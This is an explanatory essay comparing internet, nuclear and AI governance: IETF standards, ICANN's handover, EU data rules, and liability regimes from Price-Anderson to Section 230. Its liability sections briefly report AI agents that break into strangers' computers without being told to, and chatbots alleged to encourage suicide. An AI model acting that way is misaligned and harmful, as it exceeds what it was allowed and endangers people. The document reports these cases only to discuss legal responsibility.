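The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has developed the internet's main protocols since 1986. It has no formal members, and anyone may join a mailing list, criticise a draft or write one. Participants like to quote the computer scientist David Clark, who said in 1992 that they reject "kings, presidents and voting" and believe in "rough consensus and running code". "Running code" means that participants give working software more weight than an elegant theory.

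Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, thought that even some of the organisation's leaders misunderstood rough consensus. Suppose a working group has to choose between two data formats. If the chair asks whether everyone is happy with format A, some people will object, but others would object to format B. Resnick advises the chair to ask instead whether anyone cannot live with format A, and why. The group then fixes the problem or explains why the drawbacks of a fix would outweigh its benefits. If the objector still disagrees, the chair can declare rough consensus as long as the group has really considered the objection, and the objector can appeal.

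The chair looks for unanswered objections rather than counting supporters, so five people with a sound technical objection can hold up a hundred who want to go ahead. Chairs sometimes ask each side to hum, to gauge opinion without a vote. Resnick wrote his memo because working groups were drifting towards majority rule or trading objections. When two people each agree to drop an objection if the other does the same, both technical problems remain unsolved.

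This procedure is good at finding engineering mistakes and gives the IETF some independence from governments. Vermeer reports that the organisation once refused an American request to change its protocols so that officials could lawfully intercept communications. But the outcome depends on who can spend years on a mailing list, and many participants work for technology companies. The IETF also cannot make anyone use its standards.

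### One standard, from wish list to browser

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website. Netscape, an early browser company, created its predecessor in the mid-1990s and later handed it to the IETF. Researchers found a series of ways to break TLS. Sullivan's *A Detailed Look at RFC 8446 (a.k.a. TLS 1.3)* explains that some attacks tricked both ends of a connection into using deliberately weak ciphers left over from the 1990s. In August 2013 the engineer Eric Rescorla presented a wish list for a new version that would encrypt more of the opening exchange, remove outdated features and make connections faster.

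The document history in the IETF's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2018) shows that the engineers moved slowly. They posted the first draft in April 2014. In November 2016 the working group issued its last call for comments, then held the draft back until the end of January so that cryptographers could look for flaws. At least three published analyses used automated theorem provers. In March 2018 Alexey Melnikov, a member of the steering group, lodged a formal objection because the draft seemed to place requirements on older software, whose developers would probably never read it. He changed his position to "yes" the same day, trusting the editors to address the problem. The steering group approved the 28th revision that month, with eight members in favour and five recording no objection, according to TechTarget's *TLS 1.3 update is finalized with encryption upgrade*.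 The IETF published the standard in August, five years after the wish list.

Companies began using TLS 1.3 before it was published. SecurityWeek quoted Rescorla, of the browser maker Mozilla, as saying that Firefox and Chrome had already released draft versions and that Google, Facebook and the network company Cloudflare were running the protocol on their servers. A year later, between 27 and 30 per cent of connections from three major browsers used it. IETF's *TLS 1.3* (2019) adds that the new version was used more in its first five months than its predecessor had been in five years.

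No government required any of this. The new version requires one round trip between a browser and a website before they can exchange data, instead of two, so companies that adopted it got faster websites as well as better security.

Another IETF recommendation has been less widely followed. In 2000, the IETF recommended that network operators block outgoing packets with forged sender addresses, which attackers use to flood their victims with traffic. Many operators still do not do this filtering, which they would have to pay for and which mostly protects people on other networks.

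Suppose filtering costs an operator $10,000 a year and prevents $100,000 of damage, of which only $2,000 would have fallen on its own customers. Society would gain $90,000, but the operator would lose $8,000. In general, if a measure costs *c*, prevents harm worth *B*, and gives the company adopting it a share *s* of the benefit (2 per cent in this example), society should want it whenever *B* > *c*, but the company will adopt it only if *sB* > *c*. The designers of TLS 1.3 avoided this problem by adding a benefit that went to the adopter.

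### ICANN and the American contract

Some parts of the internet need a single list, because two websites cannot share one name. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit founded in 1998, maintains these lists. The most sensitive is the root zone, which lists every top-level domain, such as .com or .fr, and the servers that hold its records. ICANN also allocates blocks of numerical addresses to regional registries and keeps tables of the code numbers used in protocols such as TLS. It decides who may run a top-level domain and on what terms, but it has no general authority over what websites publish.

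ICANN did this work under a contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. When ICANN wanted to change the root zone, NTIA checked the request and the company Verisign published the change. The US government had planned to withdraw by 2000. It stayed because ICANN was new and because officials feared that other governments would take its place.

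Many governments disliked the United States having a formal say over everyone's domains. At the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, China, Brazil, Iran and others argued for an intergovernmental body. Their complaint about legitimacy was fair, since no treaty had given the United States this role. Defenders of ICANN answered that a UN body would be slow and would give governments that censor the internet a say in running it. The compromise left ICANN unchanged and created the Internet Governance Forum, a multistakeholder body where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners meet as equals but cannot make binding decisions. The dispute resumed in Dubai in 2012, when 89 states signed a revised telecommunications treaty and the United States and dozens of others refused, partly because they feared a larger UN role in the internet.

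Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance in 2013 made it harder for the US government to present itself as a neutral caretaker of the internet. The following March, NTIA asked ICANN to bring together the internet's users and operators to plan a handover, according to ARIN's *NTIA Announces Intention to Allow the IANA Functions Contract to Expire*. NTIA said it would not accept a plan that put governments in charge. The planners needed more time than the contract allowed, so NTIA extended it by a year in August 2015, according to Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability*. Four US states sued to stop the transfer. A federal court in Texas turned them down, and the contract expired on 1 October, as NTIA's *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract* (2016) announced.

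Ermert (2016), in *Last Formal Tie To Historic US Internet Control Is Cut*, calls this the end of direct American oversight of changes to the root zone. The daily work hardly changed. NTIA reported that Verisign continued to maintain the root zone file, now under a contract with ICANN. ICANN's new independence was seriously tested in March 2022, when Ukraine asked it to remove Russia's domains after the Russian invasion and ICANN refused.

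The transition is weak evidence that the United States would share control of advanced chips or models, although advocates of an international body for AI could cite it as a case in which a powerful state gave up control of a critical technology. The United States gave up a largely clerical power that was useful mainly as long as nobody abused it, whereas advanced chips and models bring military and commercial advantages.

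### Industry leads

The Wilson Quarterly quotes Vice President-elect Al Gore saying in December 1992 that the federal government should build the new high-capacity networks and then hand them to industry. By July 1997 the Clinton administration had reversed this position in favor of private leadership, and the White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, written by the presidential adviser Ira Magaziner. It set out five principles. The private sector should lead. Governments should avoid undue restrictions, and any necessary rules should be simple and predictable. Governments should also not assume that old telephone and broadcasting laws suited the internet, and they should treat online commerce consistently across borders. Clinton ordered federal agencies to follow these principles (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997).

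Magaziner argued mainly that technology moved so fast that rules would be out of date before they took effect. He also wanted to act before other governments did. The framework urged countries to quickly declare the internet free of tariffs, before anyone imposed them and interest groups formed to protect them. In Collingridge's terms, the White House hoped to entrench the absence of regulation while that was still easy. It had some success. In November 1998 Clinton said that 132 nations had agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic commerce, according to the Public Papers of the Presidents (1998). A joint statement with Australia that month recommended a "light touch" where regulation was necessary.

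The White House favored lighter regulation for some internet issues than for others. It wanted treaties and legislation to protect copyright owners, such as film and software companies, and it accepted that governments should act against fraud. But it left the privacy of people whose data companies collected to voluntary industry codes, and it looked to filters and rating systems to deal with offensive content.

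Supporters credit the policy with the growth that followed. The White House had predicted online trade worth tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century, and American companies went on to dominate much of the global internet. Light regulation probably helped, since a start-up needed nobody's permission to open a website, but it is hard to say how much. *Brief History of the Internet* (Leiner, Cerf and colleagues, 1997), written by some of the internet's inventors, calls the network one of the best examples of what sustained investment in research can achieve, and describes government, industry and universities as partners. The United States also had a large single market and plenty of venture capital. China built internet giants under heavy censorship, although it shielded them from many foreign competitors.

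### What self-regulation left undone

The White House preferred to let industry protect privacy through its own efforts, but said that if these did not provide effective protection, "we will reevaluate this policy". In May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported that only about a fifth of a random sample of busy commercial sites at least partly followed all four of its basic privacy practices, and it asked Congress for a law. Congress had already protected young children's data in 1998, but it passed no general privacy law, and a new FTC chairman dropped the request in 2001. Companies then built an advertising industry on detailed records of what people did online.

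The framework treated security similarly. It relied on voluntary measures and on the hope that customers would demand safe products, even though the Morris worm had disabled thousands of computers in 1988. Customers can rarely judge how secure software is, and many of the people harmed by an insecure computer have no connection to its owner. Voluntary standards such as TLS 1.3 can improve security a great deal, but they tend to fail in cases like the forged-address problem.

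The framework relied on competition to protect consumers. Open protocols kept some markets open. For example, a Gmail user can still write to someone who uses any other email service. But companies didn't have to make their social networks, app stores or search engines work together in this way. People joined the social network their friends were on, and the largest became very hard to leave. In August 2024, an American court found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. Vermeer notes that internet service providers have also consolidated, which some people see as a departure from the internet's competitive origins.

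### Why the rules came late, and from Europe

In the United States, the Constitution's free-speech guarantee limited what the government could demand of platforms, Congress had given them broad immunity for what users posted, and the companies were an important national industry. European governments had less to lose from regulation because the firms were mostly foreign, and they had a privacy tradition to build on. The EU had adopted a data protection directive in 1995, and the White House explained in its 1997 framework how it hoped to persuade the Europeans to accept industry self-regulation instead.

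National authorities enforced the directive unevenly and with small fines. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced it in May 2018. Organisations must have a legal basis for using personal data and must report serious breaches to the authorities within 72 hours. People have the right to see their data and, in many cases, to have it deleted. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The regulation also covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU.

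Regulators have used these powers. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for transferring Europeans' data to the United States, and TikTok €530 million in 2025 over transfers to China. But a large case can take years, and the appeal several more. Critics have long complained that one small country's regulator handles too many of the biggest cases. The law also hurt smaller firms. The economist Joel Waldfogel and three colleagues estimated that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after it took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. In November 2025 the European Commission itself proposed loosening some of the rules.

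The Digital Services Act deals with content and platform design. Platforms must give users a way to report illegal material, and when they remove a post, they must explain why and allow appeals. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services pose to society, reduce them, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. The Commission can fine these large platforms up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

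Some companies changed their products under this pressure. In 2024, after the Commission raised concerns about addiction, TikTok permanently ended a scheme in the EU that paid users to watch videos. The Commission issued its first fine only in December 2025, two years after opening the investigation. X had to pay €120 million for misleading account badges and for withholding advertising and research data. That month the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of its AI chatbot, Grok, which users had prompted to make sexualised images of real people.

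These laws clearly improve on the 1997 framework by the five markers, because European regulators can inspect and punish companies whether or not they have volunteered. There is stronger evidence that companies have spent money on lawyers than that people are better protected.

### AI standards that pay and AI standards that cost

A company needed TCP/IP to reach the internet, so it benefited from following the protocol immediately. Some AI standards offer the same kind of incentive. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, which lets an AI model use outside tools and data through a common interface. OpenAI and Google announced support within months, because a model that can use thousands of existing tools is more valuable than one that cannot. In December 2025 Anthropic handed the protocol to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared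 software projects. The protocol's engineers added a standard way to control who may use a remote tool only in a revision four months after the first release, much as the internet's designers left encryption for later.

Safety measures usually fail the *sB* > *c* test. A developer that spends three months checking whether its model could help make a biological weapon bears the whole cost, loses ground to competitors and gets only a small part of the benefit. Some measures do help the company itself. Protecting model weights from thieves also protects its investment, and preventing its agents from attacking a stranger's computers spares it embarrassment and perhaps lawsuits. But the company's share of the benefit from preventing the largest harms is tiny, because it cannot lose more than it is worth.

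A technical standard can struggle when following it means giving something up, as has happened with robots.txt, a file that website owners can use to ask automated crawlers to stay away from certain pages. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published the convention as a formal specification in 2022, but a crawler that obeys it gives up data, and publishers have repeatedly accused AI companies of ignoring it. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group to define signals for whether a page may be used to train AI. A common vocabulary would make publishers' wishes clear but would not by itself make developers comply.

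Governments and customers can increase the share of a standard's benefits that goes to its adopters. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI risks. Companies including Anthropic have obtained certificates because cautious business customers like to see them, but the auditor checks a company's procedures and does not certify that its models are safe. The EU's AI Act offers a stronger incentive, because a company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirements.

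This arrangement also makes the law depend on how fast the standards bodies work. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, Europe's two main standards bodies, to deliver the AI standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline and did not release the first draft for public comment until that October. A month later the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready. A five-year wait for TLS 1.3 was acceptable because the older version kept working in the meantime, but AI models change too quickly for standards to take that long.

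### A success to repeat or a mistake to avoid

At the 2023 hearing where Altman proposed an IAEA for AI, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat that failure with AI. Two years later, Senator Ted Cruz presented the Clinton administration's internet policy as the model for AI. Vermeer's view of the early internet is closer to Cruz's. Vermeer thinks it may be a best-case scenario for governance led by the private sector, but he declines to say whether governments should have kept more control.

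Others admire the internet's openness. Vermeer cites a 2023 Mozilla statement calling for openness, transparency and broad access in AI. Support for the "internet model" does not always mean support for light regulation, because people can want open standards and published code for AI and still want privacy and competition law.

Cruz's side makes a reasonable argument about 1997. Social media barely existed, so officials could not have written good rules for it, and a law designed around the websites of the day might have protected those sites from new competitors. The risks officials could foresee were also modest compared with those that Amodei and other AI executives now describe. Blumenthal's side has the better argument about the years that followed. NIH had kept its promise of yearly reviews for gene splicing. The White House promised to reconsider its privacy policy if self-regulation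 failed, but it set no date, did not say how failure would be measured and made nobody responsible for acting on the result. When the Federal Trade Commission reported three years later that most sites fell short, Congress could ignore the report without consequence.

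## Who pays for harm: liability caps and immunities

An internet operator saves money by not filtering forged addresses, while strangers bear most of the damage. Courts can change that incentive by making a company pay for the harm it causes. No official has to foresee the harm or write a safety rule, and the company, which usually knows its product best, chooses the precautions. The Trump administration prefers liability over new AI rules. "The best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026, as quoted in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

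### A $100 billion accident and a $10 billion company

Suppose an activity has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, an expected cost of $100 million a year. A safety programme that costs $30 million a year and halves the risk would save $50 million a year, so a company that had to pay for all the damage would buy it. But a company with $10 billion in assets can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million a year. The programme would save it $5 million a year, too little to justify the cost. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

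| Arrangement | Company's expected yearly cost | Saving from halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Company can pay for all the damage | $100 million | $50 million |
| Company owns $10 billion and has no insurance | $10 million | $5 million |
| Law makes the company immune | $0 | $0 |
| Company must insure the full $100 billion | At least $100 million | $50 million |

The last row holds only if the insurer estimates the risk correctly, notices the safety programme and lowers the premium.

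These figures assume strict liability, under which a victim must only prove that the company caused the harm. Under negligence, a more common rule, the victim must also prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, which is hard when the company holds the evidence.

Some AI developers have assets worth far more than $10 billion. A company with the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised in November would face most of the expected cost in the example, but less than 1 per cent of the expected cost of a pandemic that caused $10 trillion of damage.

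### The Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, American utilities and reactor makers were unwilling to build nuclear plants while one accident could bankrupt them. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage, but private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that September. It required operators to buy the $60 million of insurance and committed the government to cover up to $500 million more. It also capped liability at the combined $560 million, which was 8 per cent of the property damage in the study's worst case.

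In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's money with a pool funded by reactor owners. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The pool covers 95 reactors, so it can provide about $15 billion. The site's insurance and a surcharge of up to 5 per cent bring the total to just over $16 billion. If damages exceed that total, Congress has promised only to decide whether victims need further relief.

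The Act also channels claims to the operator. If a faulty valve causes an accident, the operator's cover pays even if the manufacturer was at fault. Suppliers therefore don't need their own nuclear insurance, and victims don't have to work out which company to pursue. After the most serious accidents, operators also give up most of their legal defences, which makes their liability close to strict.

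When the Three Mile Island accident happened in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurers had $140 million available for claims. Their adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and made up lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, the insurers had paid about $71 million, including legal costs, so the other reactor owners never had to contribute. Regulators decided the accident did not meet the Act's definition of an extraordinary event, so the companies kept their usual legal defences.

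Critics call the cap a subsidy, because operators pay nothing to cover damage above it. Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion, although that includes dismantling the plant. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, answers that the Act has cost taxpayers very little. Both claims can be true, because no American accident has come near the cap, but covering an operator's risk is worth money even in years without an accident. If each reactor has a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion accident, the expected damage from the $84 billion above the cap is $840,000 a year per reactor. At 1 in 10,000, it is $8.4 million. The average premium for a single-reactor site was about $1.1 million in 2025. Since nobody knows the odds precisely, the subsidy could be slightly smaller than the premium or several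 times larger.

Defenders can also point out that a bankrupt utility might pay victims much less than $16 billion. The Act is better at compensating victims than at making operators careful, because the owner of the failed reactor contributes no more to the pool than any other owner. But sharing the cost gives owners a reason to watch each other. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how the utilities' insurer requires its members to join an industry body that inspects plants. That body once got two senior executives dismissed by telling their board and the regulator that they had ignored warnings.

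### Section 230 and the T-shirt advertisements

Early court decisions in the United States gave online services a reason not to moderate, because moderating could make them liable for what others posted. In 1991 a judge ruled that CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter because the company had not reviewed it. In 1995 another judge treated Prodigy, which screened its message boards for offensive language, as the publisher of an anonymous attack on the brokerage Stratton Oakmont.

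Congress enacted Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, and it protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Neither protection blocks federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims.

A federal appeals court soon read the first protection broadly. Days after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous user of America Online (AOL) posted an advertisement for T-shirts that joked about the attack, giving the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received death threats and many angry calls. AOL took the advertisement down, but new ones appeared, and he sued AOL over the delay. Traditionally, a bookseller who knows that a book is defamatory can be liable for selling it. In *Zeran v. AOL* (1997), the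 court ruled that Section 230 barred this kind of claim too, so AOL owed Zeran nothing even after it knew about the advertisements. The court reasoned that a service with millions of posts would otherwise delete whatever anyone complained about.

The EU chose a different rule in its e-commerce directive of 2000, and the Digital Services Act keeps it. A host is immune until it learns of illegal material, and must then remove it promptly. Congress adopted a similar system for copyright in 1998. These rules give victims a remedy, but the Zeran court's worry was reasonable. A host that receives a complaint runs a legal risk if it keeps the post, and usually none if it deletes it.

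American judges have recently narrowed Section 230. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge rejects its Section 230 defence. Cope (2026) warns that services will have to fight long and costly cases before they can win (*Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*). Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt that early dismissal was the law's real benefit. Meta is also citing Section 230 to try to overturn a Los Angeles verdict that it and Google harmed a young woman's mental health. The company argues that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*).

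Price-Anderson and Section 230 both shielded a young industry from lawsuits that might have scared off investors. But reactor operators had to buy insurance and run their plants under a federal licence to get their liability cap, while online services received immunity without either condition. People harmed by a reactor can claim from a fund, whereas Zeran could seek damages only from a poster he could not identify.

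Part of the difference is justified. A few dozen utilities can carry insurance and obtain licences, but the same requirements would have closed most hobbyist forums, and requiring a licence to publish would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The difference in how Congress reviewed the two laws is harder to justify. Price-Anderson had an expiry date from the start, so Congress has had to renew it repeatedly, most recently in 2024, through 2065. Congress also ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to report by the end of 2021 on whether to continue or change the Act. Section 230 has no expiry date, and Congress left it almost unchanged as the companies it protected became some of the largest in the world.

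### Does Section 230 cover text that a model writes?

Section 230 protects a service from liability for other people's information, but a chatbot composes new text. The law's two main sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it does not cover that text.

In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors sued over fraudulent Facebook advertisements for a Chinese stock, alleging that Meta's generative AI tool had written some of the false text. In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, because that language was Meta's creation even if the scammers had inspired it. On the same day he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a similar case in which the victims blamed Meta only for amplifying the advertisements. One reading of the two rulings, in Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), is that Section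 230 does not protect new material from a model but may protect verbatim copies.

The opposite view has some force. National Law Review's *Bouck Could Make It Easier to Sue Tech Companies* points out that a generative tool depends on what its user asks for and works the same way whether the user is honest or not. Courts have called other tools neutral for that reason. One trial judge's ruling also doesn't bind other courts, and the investors still lost in June, when the judge held that blaming Meta for false statements had turned their case into a securities claim that federal law barred them from bringing under state law.

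### Chatbots as products

Even without Section 230, a victim still needs a legal basis for suing. A Florida mother who blamed Character Technologies for her son's suicide argued that its chatbot was a defective product, while the company argued that the chatbot was a service. The judge let the case proceed because the complaint concerned design features, such as the lack of age checks, according to *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, from Moody's.

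OpenAI is contesting the same point in suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). On 25 November it asked the court to dismiss the amended claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

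On 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for claiming that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists alleged harms including encouraging suicide, giving dangerous medical advice and collecting children's data. Iowa added a count over the testing of autonomous agents. A deception claim concerns a company's own statements, so it largely avoids Section 230 and the argument about products.

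Legislators have settled some of these questions. California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI acted on its own, but they can still argue that they took ordinary care or could not have foreseen the harm, according to the website Humanoid Liability. The EU's revised product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in Congress in 2025, would also classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), published by Hawley's office.

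### Agents that break the law

Product liability law fits an injured customer better than a stranger whose computers an AI agent attacks. The main American hacking law requires intent, which is hard to prove when nobody told the agent to break in. Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted by Stanciuc, warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable". In August an appeals court held that under the hacking law only a person, not the software, gains access to a computer. Techdirt notes that courts still have to decide which person that is.

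Contracts can change who pays for harm. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that a leading provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. This moves the cost to companies that cannot inspect or retrain the model.

Bills in Congress differ over how much a victim should have to prove. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue, Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. It would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable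 care. A Senate draft from September would instead combine a duty of care with federal power to block unsafe models, and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

### Nuclear liability law for AI

The strictest of these ideas would still leave a judgment-proof company with too little to lose. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) outlines a model law that would make frontier developers strictly liable for disasters that kill at least 100 people or destroy $1 billion of property. The law would void contracts that shift this cost to customers, and would keep developers who publish their weights liable for foreseeable disasters for five years. The outline doesn't require insurance, so the $10 billion company in the example would still face $10 million a year instead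 of $100 million.

Trout borrows more from Price-Anderson. He would make developers alone strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have, and require them to carry insurance for these events. He would cap liability far above what a developer could pay by itself. He doubts that raising the cap much beyond about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would just discourage development. He also argues that the leading developer is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. Insurance premiums would make that company pay for the risk in advance, even if its executives thought the risk was small.

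Trout's plan depends on insurers being able to price the risk and pay for the damage. After almost seventy years, American nuclear insurers cover $500 million per site, or 0.5% of the damage in the example. A shared pool could add more, but AI has only a few frontier developers. If five of them had to match the reactor owners' $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion. Trout expects insurers to pool their capacity, inspect developers and build engineering models where accident records are lacking, as they did for nuclear power. That will be harder for AI because AI models change much faster than reactor designs.

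*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also recommends learning from civil nuclear power, but concedes that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes can seem unclear. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident". The ruling on Three Mile Island shows how much such a definition can matter, since it put the country's best-known reactor accident outside the Act's strictest rules.

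Trout would have the government handle risks too large for any insurer. Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident could easily have become an uninsurable disaster. Suppose there are ten such accidents for every $100 billion catastrophe, and a court charges the company $9 billion for each. These damages would cost the company an expected $90 million a year. Added to the $10 million it already faces, that would restore its expected liability to the full $100 million a year without insurance. But a court would have to estimate how much worse each accident might have been, and experts would probably disagree about that for an event like the Hugging Face breach.

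## Regulators, conflicts of interest and learning from accidents

A safety regulator, unlike a court, employs its own experts and can demand precautions before anything goes wrong. The United States has regulated civilian nuclear power since the 1950s, at first through an agency that also had the job of promoting it.

### The Atomic Energy Commission's conflicting jobs

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 and gave it a near-monopoly of nuclear technology. In 1954 Congress opened the field to private companies. The AEC now had to make weapons, encourage a nuclear power industry and protect the public from that industry's hazards. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, calls these jobs "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". The country did not urgently need nuclear electricity, but its leaders feared that Britain or the Soviet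 Union would get ahead. Willard Libby, one of the five commissioners, said in 1955 that the great danger was unnecessary regulation, which might kill the technology at birth.

A utility needed one licence to build a nuclear plant and another to run it. It first submitted a safety analysis and applied for a construction permit. The AEC's staff and a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed the application, and the commissioners decided. After building the plant, the utility applied for the operating licence. The AEC granted the construction permit on "reasonable assurance" that the plant could operate safely, and left unsolved problems to be worked out during construction. That let the industry start while engineers still knew little about large reactors. But by the time the AEC decided on the operating licence, the utility had spent most of the money,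 so a refusal would have been very costly.

An early case showed that the commission put promoting nuclear power ahead of regulating its safety. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it burns, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The advisory committee reported that it had too little information to say the reactor would be safe there. The commissioners issued the permit anyway. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

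### The emergency-cooling dispute

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the used fuel is still radioactive. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before it melts. Until the mid-1960s engineers believed that the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, would hold even if the core melted. Then manufacturers began building much larger reactors without enlarging the containment buildings in proportion. In 1967 an AEC task force conceded that a melted core might break through. Public safety now depended on the emergency cooling, which nobody had tested in realistic conditions. The AEC was building a test reactor in Idaho to do so, but it kept diverting safety money to its fast breeder programme.

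In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model reactor, whose core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure held the emergency water back, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The experiment cast doubt on the calculations used to predict that real emergency cooling systems would work, but it did not prove that they would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways.

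Walker writes that the AEC tried to keep the results from the public, and even withheld them from the congressional committee that supervised it, while it rushed to issue interim rules. When the news emerged, critics demanded a halt to licensing. The AEC then held public hearings, which opened in early 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. Daniel Ford, a critic then in his twenties, testified that he was astonished by how many people at the AEC's own laboratories disagreed with its official position, according to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019).

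The hearings led to only small, though important, changes in the interim rules. In 1975 a federal appeals court upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down or slow twenty plants over the issue, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). The AEC's engineering judgement was therefore at least defensible, but its secrecy damaged its credibility, because people who knew that the agency wanted reactors built had no reason to believe it when it called them safe.

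Critics had long wanted to separate the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) two jobs, promoting nuclear power and regulating it, and the oil embargo of 1973 helped bring this about. President Richard Nixon asked for a new agency that could license plants faster. Congress passed the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which moved research and development to one agency and regulation to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC opened in January 1975 with much the same staff and the same rules. It no longer had to promote nuclear power, but its engineers still held the beliefs about accidents they had formed at the AEC.

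### Defence in depth and a number for safety

Nuclear engineers rely on defence in depth, which means several layers of protection, each able to stop an accident if the one before it fails. If a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 years at a given reactor, and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, the core melts about once in 100,000 years. If the containment fails in one meltdown out of ten, a large release of radioactive material happens once in a million years.

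These multiplications are correct only if the layers fail for separate reasons. In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a lighted candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, including the backups. Suppose a fire that disables both the normal and the emergency cooling occurs once in 10,000 years. The yearly chance of a meltdown in the example then rises from 1 in 100,000 to 11 in 100,000.

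In 1986 the NRC adopted numerical safety goals. Under one of them, a reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a neighbour's risk of sudden accidental death. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal allows an added risk of 5 in 10 million. That risk is too small to measure directly, so NRC staff use a simpler benchmark, which is that a reactor's core should suffer serious damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. The reactor in the example easily meets this benchmark without the fire but narrowly misses it with the fire. If all 95 American reactors were exactly at the benchmark, one core would suffer serious damage about every 105 years on average.

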